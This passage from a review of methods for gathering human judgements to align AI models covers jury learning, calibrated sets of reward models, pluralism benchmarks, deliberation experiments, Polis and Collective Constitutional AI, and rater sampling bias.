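4. It repeats the draw many times and reports the verdict of the median jury, together with the share of juries that would have decided otherwise.

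The repeated draws matter because people in the same group disagree so much. A seat's description only loosely determines how its occupant will vote.

The program can also look for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict. Suppose members of one group would give a comment an average score of 1.5, members of another would give it 0.6, and the filter removes anything above 1. A jury with six members of each group averages 1.05, so the filter removes the comment. Replacing one juror from the first group with one from the second lowers the average to 0.975 and the comment stays, which shows a moderator that the verdict depends on one juror.

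Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on whole juries by comparing its predicted average with the real one for 550 comments that ten people had rated. Its error was 0.27, against 0.41 for a standard classifier. When predicting individual ratings, the standard classifier had an error of 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.62 and 0.65, narrowing the gap between the two groups from 0.29 to 0.03.

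They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could analyse the choices of 16. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. Of the juries' verdicts, 14% differed from those of a standard classifier. Some of those differences may be due to the new method rather than the moderators' choices, because two different programs would probably disagree on some comments even with the same mix of raters.

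### Reward models that split as the raters do

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues propose training language models with several reward models instead of one. If 70% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. They call this pairwise calibration.

Let the reward models be $r_1, \dots, r_k$, with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to 1, and let $p(x, y_1, y_2)$ be the share of raters who prefer reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The set is calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if

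$$\text{average of}\;\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big] - p(x,y_1,y_2)\Big)^2 \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The average is over prompts and over pairs of replies from the starting model. A single reward model has to side entirely with one reply, so on a pair that divides raters 60 to 40 its squared error is at least 0.16.

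A fairly small set of reward models can be enough. If we draw $k$ raters at random and build a separate reward model that copies each one perfectly, the share of the $k$ who prefer $y_1$ on any pair has variance $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Some choice of $k$ raters must do at least as well as the average choice, so 25 reward models can achieve an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, or a typical error of ten percentage points.

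But nobody can copy a rater perfectly from a few comparisons. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is NP-hard even with only one prompt, meaning that no known fast method solves every case. In practice, they add reward models one at a time, training each to reduce the remaining error. The resulting sets had a lower error than the best possible single reward model.

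The method is convenient because it needs only the share of raters who prefer each option in a pair, not a record of who chose what. But this means it again cannot distinguish the polarised population from the mixed one, because the two have the same win rates for every pair. If the options A to F are replies, two reward models, one ranking them ABCDEF with a weight of 0.6 and the other FEDCBA with a weight of 0.4, are perfectly calibrated for both populations, even though nobody in the mixed population holds the second ranking. A developer who trained one language model on each reward model, and used them in proportion to their weights, would serve reply F 40% of the time to the mixed population, where it is nobody's favourite.

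Halpern and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true mix of raters from these shares, and aim only to find a set of reward models that fits them. Such a set might include extreme models, but they prove that developers can remove the worst without too much loss. This guarantee is weak when people are deeply divided. If even the best single reward model disagrees with a random rater on 30% of pairs, the theorem guarantees that extreme models carry at most half the weight only when "extreme" is defined as disagreeing on more than 90% of pairs.

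A developer with a calibrated set of reward models can show users several answers, let each user choose which reward model to follow, or pick a reward model at random for each request. The random choice is meant to achieve distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a population does.

### Measuring the distance between distributions

To check whether a model has achieved this, evaluators need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Wu and Bodhwani discuss two common ones. The total variation distance between the human shares $P$ and the model's shares $Q$ is

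$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|,$$

which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}.$$

Suppose 70% of people give one answer, 20% another and 10% a third.

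| Model's shares | TV | JS |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.10 | 0.040 |

The second model never gives an answer that one in ten people give. Total variation is the same for both models, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is almost six times larger for the second. But 0.04 is still small, and neither measure shows which answer is missing. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking separately for missing answers.

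Both measures also miss errors about groups if evaluators apply them only to the whole population. In the earlier example by Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large one choose option A. Compare three models that try to answer as a member of each group would:

| Model's share of option A for each group | TV for the population | TV for each group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0 |
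| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 20% and 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

The last model, which swaps the two groups' answers, would come closer to each group if it ignored group membership. Evaluators can detect the swap only if the human data still show which group gave each answer.

A model that matches people's answers also matches their errors, which is a more basic limitation. If three raters in nine misremember when a bridge opened, a perfectly matched model will get the date wrong a third of the time. Matching makes sense for questions on which people really hold different views, so it depends on telling those differences apart from errors, which repeated ratings help to do.

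### Whether people find their own view in a reply

For many contested questions, a single reply can describe several views, which is the aim of Overton pluralism. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models do this by asking the people who hold those views.

They recruited 1,208 people to resemble the US population and gave each of them three of 60 questions, on subjects from tariffs to whether soulmates exist. Participants wrote down their own view, then rated the replies of eight models from 1 to 5 for how well each represented that view. They also voted on statements that other participants had written, and the researchers used these votes to sort people into clusters, each standing for a viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if its holders give the reply an average of at least 4. A model's score is

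$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{viewpoints covered on question } i}{\text{viewpoints found on question } i}.$$

On gun control, for instance, the procedure found six viewpoints. The reply from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, one held by about 61% of participants and one by about 5%, so it scored 0.33. The other seven models covered none. In a version of the score that weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it, o4-mini's reply scored 0.66.

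Over all 60 questions, adjusted scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, and most differences between models could be due to chance. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it, the score is 0.69, so nearly a third of the viewpoints were missed by all eight models. On the weighted version, a model that always pleased only the largest group would score 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored lower.

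All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a language model to predict how humans would rate three later models on the 15 political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19.

The clusters reflect real differences. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own cluster and 49% of those from outside it. But some clusters are tiny, because only about 60 people answered each question. On the question about diversity programmes, the procedure found four viewpoints, one of which seems to have belonged to a single person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only that viewpoint, which gave it an unweighted score of 0.25 and a weighted score of 0.017. The unweighted score counts one person's opinion, which might include a misreading or a careless click, as much as one held by half the sample.

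*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) criticises the score because it always improves when a reply includes more perspectives. Adding one group's view may make another group like the reply less, and long replies are harder to read. In practice, human ratings partly limit this problem, since people may feel less well represented when their view gets one sentence among ten. But raters judge only representation, so a tedious reply can still score well. This matters more once developers optimise for the score. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) already describes training models to cover more views and testing them on this benchmark with a model judge.

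Wu and Bodhwani suggest pairing coverage with validity, the share of the views in a reply that people actually hold. If a reply lists ten views and people hold only five of them, its validity is 0.5, even if its coverage is perfect.

Other tests don't rely on fixed survey questions or clusters of people. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks real online discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's reply covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed their own belief, so models seem to leave out other people's views when a user might most need to hear them. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares a model's outputs with individual human responses, so it doesn't need to define categories in advance.

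Covering many views may also conflict with looking neutral. Raters in a separate study tended to see models with higher coverage as more politically slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. But that correlation is based on only seven models and could easily be due to chance.

### Who chooses the jury

Even if perspectivists keep every dissenting rating, a moderator still has to delete a comment or leave it up. If one person picks the jury whose ratings decide this, critics can reasonably ask what perspectivists have gained by keeping the dissent.

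Gordon and colleagues agree that someone has to choose the jury, and say that whoever builds the system is responsible for that choice. But they argue that every system already has a jury. With the standard classifier, nobody had to defend the choice because nobody noticed making it. That classifier follows the people who happened to label its training data, 74% of whom were White.

Keeping the individual ratings also shows where the choice of jury matters. The moderators' juries left 86% of verdicts unchanged, so people who disagree about the right jury could set those cases aside and argue about the rest. They can also check whether changing one seat on the jury, or six, would change the verdict on a particular comment.

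Even when the choice of jury is visible, it can be a bad one. A platform could try one jury after another until it got the verdict it wanted, then present the result as the judgement of a diverse panel. Committing to a jury before anyone sees its verdicts would prevent the crudest form of this. Gordon and colleagues imagine a community agreeing on its jury, which is fairer than leaving the choice to one developer, but someone must then decide who takes part.

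Presenting several views without choosing between them is often the best available answer to a political question, but it doesn't help when the user wants one translation or one bedtime story. Even a balanced reply depends on decisions about which opinions count as distinct and how small a group must be before the reply can leave out its view.

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. Perspectivism is mostly about learning what people believe. Its critics are right that it cannot replace an aggregation rule, but that is a poor reason to discard the ratings, because every such rule needs them as input.

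The jurors in jury learning also never discuss the comments they judge. A real juror who saw nothing wrong with a comment might vote differently after another juror explained the slur in it. Drawing more juries from the same first reactions cannot show how often that would happen.

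## Judgements collected after discussion

Quick ratings record what people think before any discussion. Advocates of deliberation want raters to exchange reasons before making their final judgements, because they believe these are the judgements raters would stand by.

The argument for discussion is strongest for questions that most people have never considered, such as whether a chatbot should help a teenager plan a three-day fast. A rater who sees this question as the thirtieth item of the afternoon will answer it, but the answer may depend mostly on the tone of the chatbot's reply. If a developer is going to train a model on the rater's answer, it seems odd to prefer the one given before the rater had thought about the question. The argument is much weaker for matters of taste. A parent already knows whether their child likes dragons, and a debate might only talk them out of it.

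Discussion can make people more accurate, make them agree more, or narrow the spread of their views. These effects are easy to confuse because people who have just reached agreement usually feel that they are also right.

### What discussion does to a vote

In the terms of the jury theorems, discussion tends to make people more competent but less independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes both effects to people sharing their sources. Each person gains evidence and ways of looking at it, and so is more likely to be right, but because they all now rely on the same evidence, they are also more likely to be wrong together. A group whose members already think alike gains little from discussion because they have little to share.

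Discussion can help a lot when a minority of raters know something the others don't. Suppose 30% of raters recognise a coded slur. If everyone votes separately, the slur is judged harmless by 70% to 30%. If the raters instead discuss it in random groups of five, about 83% of the groups will include someone who recognises it. If those people persuade their groups more than about 60% of the time, most groups reach the right answer, and so does a majority vote among the groups.

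The loss is easiest to see when no rater has special knowledge. If 55 independent raters are each right 60% of the time and vote separately, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If they instead discuss the question and all adopt the same opinion, their 55 votes count as one, and the discussion was worthwhile only if that opinion is right more than 93% of the time.

Eleven separate groups of five have a much easier task. A simple vote within a group would be right 68% of the time. If discussion raises this to just over 71%, a majority vote among the eleven groups is as accurate as one among the 55 separate raters. At 75%, the groups' majority is right almost 97% of the time. These figures are too optimistic for real raters, since every group reads the same reply and can be misled in the same way, but they show why it helps to keep the groups apart.

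The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an individual's competence might rise with group size up to a point and then fall, because some groups are too large to discuss anything well and their members feel less responsible for the result.

### Seeing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people learn one another's answers but not their reasons. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, students saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's answers, depending on the condition.

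When students could see others' answers, the spread of their estimates fell sharply and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate.

An identity explains how people can improve individually while the group stands still. If $t$ is the truth, $x_i$ is person $i$'s estimate and $\bar x$ is the average of $n$ estimates, then

$$(t - \bar x)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(t - x_i)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar x)^2.$$

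The error of the average equals the average individual error minus the spread. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 60, 90 and 120, then move towards their average of 90.

| Guesses | Average individual error | Spread | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 90, 120 | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| 75, 90, 105 | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| 84, 90, 96 | 124 | 24 | 100 |

Individual guesses get much better, but only because everyone moves towards what was already the group's average. In the last row the truth is outside the range of guesses, so someone who consulted these three people would be confident in a wrong answer. Lorenz and colleagues found a milder version of this, in which the truth moved from the middle of the estimates towards the edge.

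Social influence doesn't always have this effect. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect depends jointly on how the initial estimates are distributed and how centralised the network is, meaning how far a few people's answers reach everybody else.

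### Small groups that talk

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment run from the stage with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Participants first wrote down estimates of eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five to discuss four of the questions, with one minute to agree on an answer to each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again on their own.

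The main analysis used the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete answers. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial estimates. Having a second try doesn't explain this, because on the four questions that groups had not discussed, revising reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%.

In the study by Navajas and colleagues, views converged within groups, as in Zurich, but the groups moved further apart. Each group's agreed answer was also less biased than the average of its members' first guesses, so discussion moved the group towards the truth. One or two groups did no better than the same number of people answering separately. Averaging three or more groups did better, because their remaining errors could cancel out.

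The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of every initial answer in the auditorium. Choosing people from different groups rather than the same ones reduced the error by 26% on average. Raters who have just talked to each other partly repeat each other, so it is better to take two raters from different conversations than two from the same one.

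Some of the benefit may come from groups discarding wild guesses, which can badly distort an average. In the Zurich experiment, the average first guess at Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, while the true figure was 184 and the median guess was 130. But discarding wild guesses does not explain all of the benefit, because Navajas and colleagues removed the most extreme answers and found that the groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the median of their members' guesses, or any of six other simple rules for combining them. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants mostly said they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

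Estimating the height of a tower suits this sort of reasoning because one person may remember the number of floors and another the height of a nearby building. Checking a claim in a model's reply is similar, but deciding whether the reply is condescending is different, and for that we need evidence from people who disagree about labels.

### Which disputed labels discussion settles

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 online workers for two tasks. In one, workers used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. In the other, they decided whether a product review was sarcastic, with no definition to follow. Workers first labelled the texts alone. They then discussed disputed ones by text chat, in groups of three with one dissenter, and privately gave a new label. They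 could also call the case irresolvable. The analysis covered 308 discussions, about a third of which had only two people because a member had dropped out.

On the definition task, where 25 sentences had a known answer, discussion made individual workers significantly more accurate. Rereading the text or learning that others disagreed did not, though only about 25 people took part in each of these conditions. The measured gain is probably somewhat too high, because the analysis left out workers who ended up choosing "irresolvable".

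Groups were less likely to agree when their members blamed the dispute on a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. When every member called the case a matter of taste, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of those when no member did. However, members gave these explanations after the discussion, and people who have just failed to agree may well decide that the question was subjective. Comparing tasks is a better test, and groups were no less likely to agree about sarcasm than about the well-defined relation.

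Workers' comments suggest that disputes were resolved when somebody corrected a mistake, by pointing out an overlooked detail, referring the others to the definition, or showing that they had assumed something that wasn't in the sentence. There was no such mistake to correct when workers blamed a dispute on different ideas of what sarcasm is.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separated two sources of uncertainty before choosing a remedy. A rater may be unsure how to judge an item, or raters may each be sure and still disagree. Chen and Zhang tested remedies for both on ratings of word similarity and comment toxicity.

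For the most ambiguous tenth of items, adding context reduced individual uncertainty by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments. For the most disputed tenth, people deliberated, and raters then received guidelines based on the results. Disagreement fell by 22% for word pairs but only 11% for comments, which may be because more of the disagreement about toxicity comes from values that a guideline doesn't change. Adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2% for word pairs and 4% for comments, perhaps because it gave people more to disagree about.

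With guidelines, a few people can hold the discussion and many raters can use the result. But a guideline can also produce agreement by fixing the answer in advance. If raters are required to count all jokes about religion as toxic, they will agree more, but their agreement will not show whether the jokes are harmful.

### Hearing arguments without discussing them

Discussion usually gives people new arguments and brings them together. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Its 507 human judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as supersonic aircraft. They were selected so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject. Some judges then read a debate in which two copies of an AI model defended opposite answers.

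Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among judges who read a debate alone. When judges questioned a single AI adviser, who argued for one answer that might be false, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. Seeing both sides seems to matter, although the drop after hearing one side could easily be due to chance.

In another condition, judges read the debate and then discussed it with one to three other people and a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52% to 63%, though this gain was not significant after correction for the number of tests. After the discussion, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, a difference of one judge out of 127.

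Carro and colleagues conclude that separate voting works best, but their results favour it only slightly. A simple majority vote of judges who had read the debates was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%. Their finding that a few minutes of discussion added nothing is more useful, although it comes from people who had already read the strongest arguments on both sides. In Buenos Aires, participants were given no arguments and could hear them only from other members of their group.

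For many rating tasks, it may therefore be enough to show raters a good argument for each answer and then have them vote alone. This is cheaper than arranging conversations, and raters can't pressure one another. But they all depend on whoever writes the arguments, so a persuasive error would reach every rater.

### AI mediators and AI preparation

The Habermas Machine is the best-known attempt to have a language model help a group find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They built it on Chinchilla, a model from 2022, so it belongs to an earlier generation of AI, but others still use it as a reference point.

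Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The model drafts many possible group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. The members, who never talk to each other directly, then criticise the winning draft, and the system produces a revised one in the same way.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. Views within groups also converged. The questions had no answer key, so the experiments couldn't show whether people had moved towards better answers. People may also like a group statement because it is vague, and a vague statement would be a poor instruction for a model.

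*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used AI before the discussion instead of during it. The study assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three US policy questions, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. For seven minutes, participants either talked to a chatbot, answered similar reflective questions alone in writing, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, and was instructed not to argue for a side. Participants then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

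Groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions, by a measure based on giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for common ground. About 62% of them scored above the median group that had watched the video. The improvement came from groups whose members disagreed at the start; groups whose members started on the same side showed no difference. Writing alone had no detectable effect on discussion quality.

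The scores may be biased because the same language model served as both the chatbot and the judge of the discussions. It might give higher scores to the kind of argument it had encouraged people to make. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and had people check 108 messages, which makes a large error less likely but doesn't rule out this bias.

The chatbot didn't make people change their minds more overall. The average participant moved about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale in all three conditions. The chatbot did make some of this change happen earlier. In the seven minutes before the discussion, 30% of its users revised their position, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme members of a group shrank by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. As with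 the Habermas Machine, there was no right answer to measure accuracy against.

### Statements that separate groups support

Conversations don't scale to thousands of people. Polis, an open-source website that organisers in Taiwan used in 2015 when drafting rules for Uber, instead has participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on those of others, without being able to reply. The software then finds clusters of people who vote alike, which helps show where a population divides. However, participants deliberate only to a limited extent, because they see one another's conclusions and only occasionally the reasons for them.

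Small and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it looks for statements that every cluster supports. For a statement $s$, let $N_g(s)$ be the number of people in group $g$ who voted on it and $A_g(s)$ the number who agreed. The score multiplies the groups' agreement rates:

$$C(s) = \prod_g \frac{1 + A_g(s)}{2 + N_g(s)}.$$

The added 1 and 2 prevent a few unanimous votes from counting as certainty. If three members of a group have voted and all agreed, the rate is 4/5 instead of 1. The correction hardly matters when there are many votes, so the table below ignores it. The table compares three statements in a population split into groups of 80% and 20%.

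| Statement | Agreement in the large group | Agreement in the small group | Total support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Q | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| R | 90% | 40% | 80% | 0.36 |

A majority vote or an average would rank P above Q, but the product ranks Q higher because a low rate in either group lowers the whole score. This is the welfare function of Sorensen and colleagues with $\alpha$ set to 1, applied to groups instead of individual jurors. Group size doesn't affect the score, so a group with a fifth of the population can block P as effectively as one with four fifths.

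The score therefore depends heavily on how the software draws the groups. Q and R tie in the table. If the software splits the small group into two clusters with the same agreement rates, Q scores 0.22 and R scores 0.14, with no change in votes. The split puts Q ahead even though R has 80% support overall and Q has 60%. People who expect to be in a minority also gain if the software counts them as two groups.

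A high product also doesn't mean the statement is important. Almost every group will agree that an AI system should be honest, but few people will learn from this what the system should do when honesty is cruel. Selecting for agreement across groups tends to remove the questions on which a developer most needs guidance.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to draft principles for a language model, in an experiment they called *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis found two opinion groups, which agreed about most statements.

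The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept the remaining ones that had enough support in both groups, and reworded them as instructions for choosing between replies. They then trained one model on this public constitution and another on a constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. In this kind of training, a model judges which reply better follows the principles, in place of many human ratings.

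The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It left out statements that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that AI should put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the groups disagreed about them. The models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

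The emphasis on objectivity may well have helped lower the bias, but the experiment compared only two constitutions, which also differed in wording and length, so the public's input may not explain the difference. The experiment did show that a developer can use public input to train a model without making the model less capable. It didn't test whether discussion improves the principles, because the participants didn't discuss them.

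The experiment seems to have had little direct influence on later models. Anthropic reported in the Claude 3 model card (2024) that it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. The company's own staff mainly wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world to judge possible replies and changed some of its rules for model behaviour in response. This project also collected individual judgements, without a discussion.

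### Dominant speakers and false consensus

In a discussion, the group may simply adopt the most confident person's answer. *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* measured whose private answer became the group's. Groups were more likely to adopt correct answers, but they were also more likely to adopt confident ones, whether or not they were correct. Confidence had less influence in larger groups, particularly when the confident person was wrong, which is a reason not to make groups too small.

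Unequal participation isn't always harmful. In the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, groups whose members all wrote about the same amount were less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did. One plausible reason is that in an easy case, one person points out the decisive detail and the others have little to add. Requiring everyone to contribute equally could then prolong the discussion without improving it.

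Groups settled on the majority's original answer in only about half of the 136 discussions that began two against one. Private final votes and the option of calling a case irresolvable probably made it easier for dissenters to hold out. But workers expected a bonus only if all of them chose the expert's answer, which gave a lone dissenter a reason to give in.

False consensus is harder to detect, because a group that agrees on a wrong answer looks just like one that agrees on a right one. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) proposes giving more weight to people who barely change their estimates after seeing others', on the theory that they have better information, though some of them will just be stubborn. In Buenos Aires, the groups' own agreed answers were more accurate than the estimates from a simulated version of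 this rule.

Confidence after a discussion is a poor guide to accuracy if it comes from seeing others agree, as it seems to have done in Zurich. It is more informative when it comes from hearing arguments. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate, and before talking to anyone, were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. It is therefore useful to record each rater's answer and confidence both before and after the group meets. If a group then agrees on something that none of its members believed at the start, somebody can investigate why.

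### What an hour of discussion buys

Schaekermann and colleagues paid workers $1 for a fifteen-minute session of labelling ten texts alone, and $6 in total if they completed all four sessions, which took about an hour. A developer could therefore hire six raters to work alone for the price of one who takes part in discussion. The workers also had to be online at the same time. Only 78% finished every stage, and the researchers excluded 110 of 418 groups, mostly or entirely because some members didn't finish.

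Hiring six more raters is a better use of money than discussion unless most people misread the item in the same way. A sensible compromise is to collect ratings separately and pay for discussion only of items that split the raters. This would still miss a slur that nine in ten raters overlook, because a 9 to 1 vote doesn't look like a dispute. Having raters mark how sure they are, or letting a lone dissenter ask for a discussion, would catch some of these cases. Simulating the discussion with language models is cheaper still, but it helps only if the models produce the arguments people would make.

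### People who have deliberated are no longer typical

Even a perfect discussion affects which target population the raters can represent. A developer may recruit people who match the public in age, region and politics, but after an afternoon of reading briefing papers they know things the public doesn't. In the study by Li and colleagues, participants across all conditions moved about a third of a point in half an hour towards opposing both facial recognition and work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. These shifts are small, but they went in one direction, so averaging over more groups would not remove them.

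Defenders of deliberation reply that changing people's judgements is its purpose. The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens discusses an issue before answering, to show what the public would think if it had the time and information. Judgements collected this way may be a better guide than off-the-cuff answers for writing the rules that a model should follow, but they are a worse guide for predicting whether users will like a reply, because those users will not have taken part in the discussion.

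There may also be no single answer to what an informed public would think. In Buenos Aires, discussion made the answers of separate groups differ more from one another, even though the questions had factual answers. On a contested moral question, two equally representative panels might reach opposite conclusions because of who happened to speak first. A developer can't detect this with one panel, but one who convenes ten and keeps them separate can at least report how often they agreed.

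## Who is asked, and whom the answers can represent

Suppose a landlord uses a language model to answer people who enquire about a flat. The landlord might rate its replies highly because they are short and put off time-wasters. The replies also affect the applicants, but nobody asks them to rate any. A housing lawyer might object to replies that both the landlord and the applicants like. Each of these people has some claim to belong to the target population, and we may learn little about the other groups from a sample that represents one perfectly.

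### Users, citizens, people affected and experts

*Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes a meeting at Berkeley in August 2026 on public feedback about AI, where the question of who counts as the public remained open. Dai discusses three candidates: users, people who take part in studies or polls, and anyone who wants to report a problem.

Records of ordinary use show what people do with a model, but they leave out everyone who doesn't use it, and rarely show why someone asked a question or what happened afterwards. Researchers can ask people about both in studies and polls, though the setting is more artificial. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a third approach, in which members of the public submit reports about systems already in use. These reports could reveal problems that no researcher thought to ask about.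 But people without a complaint have little reason to write in, so 200 reports of rude replies don't show whether 1% or 20% of users received one.

The choice of population can reverse the result. At the Berkeley meeting, Emma Pierson presented polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Those polls were about AI as a whole, and people might disagree less about particular replies. Still, in DICES the safety experts and the majority of lay raters gave different verdicts on about a third of the conversations.

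*Experimental Publics* connects the problem to a 1920s debate between the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey. Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could judge the details of policy. Dewey thought of a public as everyone seriously affected by other people's dealings, which would include the landlord's applicants.

The right population to ask depends on the purpose. Users are the obvious people to ask about a chatbot's default tone, while experts are the obvious people to ask whether the code it writes is secure. If a rule governs how a model treats third parties, asking only users seems hard to defend.

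A developer also has to decide whether to give equal weight to each user or to each vote. Suppose 10 heavy users each cast 50 votes and choose model A 80% of the time, while 90 light users each cast 5 votes and choose it 40% of the time. Model A wins 61% of the votes, but its share falls to 44% if each user counts equally.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how much it matters who picks a model. In late 2023 they had 1,500 people talk to 21 models and score the replies. They then simulated panels that each picked the model their members scored highest on average, and checked how well that model suited different groups. Panels of 100 American men tended to pick models that served the US sample less well than models picked by 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Panels of 100 White Americans picked models that served the population better on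 average than those picked by mixed panels, but were worse for people who weren't White.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* introduced HUMAINE, a newer dataset of judgements from 23,404 people in the UK and US. Model rankings varied more with raters' age than with their politics or ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so chance explains some of these differences, but it probably affects all three kinds of group about equally.

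### How a sample drifts away from its population

Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific and required English, so they could reach only English speakers who had signed up there. Outside the UK and US, Prolific's workers are concentrated in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 separate national studies with quotas to balance the regions. The final sample still had too many White, Western and educated people, and 84% of participants had already used a language model, directly or inside another product.

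Only some of the people researchers can reach agree to take part. Dai notes that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that people at the meeting were unsure how this affects who volunteers. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), in which Prolific raters assessed advice from language models, warns that people who opt into longer rating tasks may differ from a general lay audience.

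Even a weak link between taking part and holding a certain opinion can do a lot of damage. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in 2018 that the error of a sample's average is

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma,$$

where $f$ is the share of the population in the sample, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings in the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and giving a high rating. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulated a biased choice of which model responses to label, picking responses that a participant had rejected about twice as often as the others. With 5% of the responses labelled, $\rho$ had a size of only 0.029. Yet the bias matched that of a typical opt-in survey panel, which people join by volunteering.

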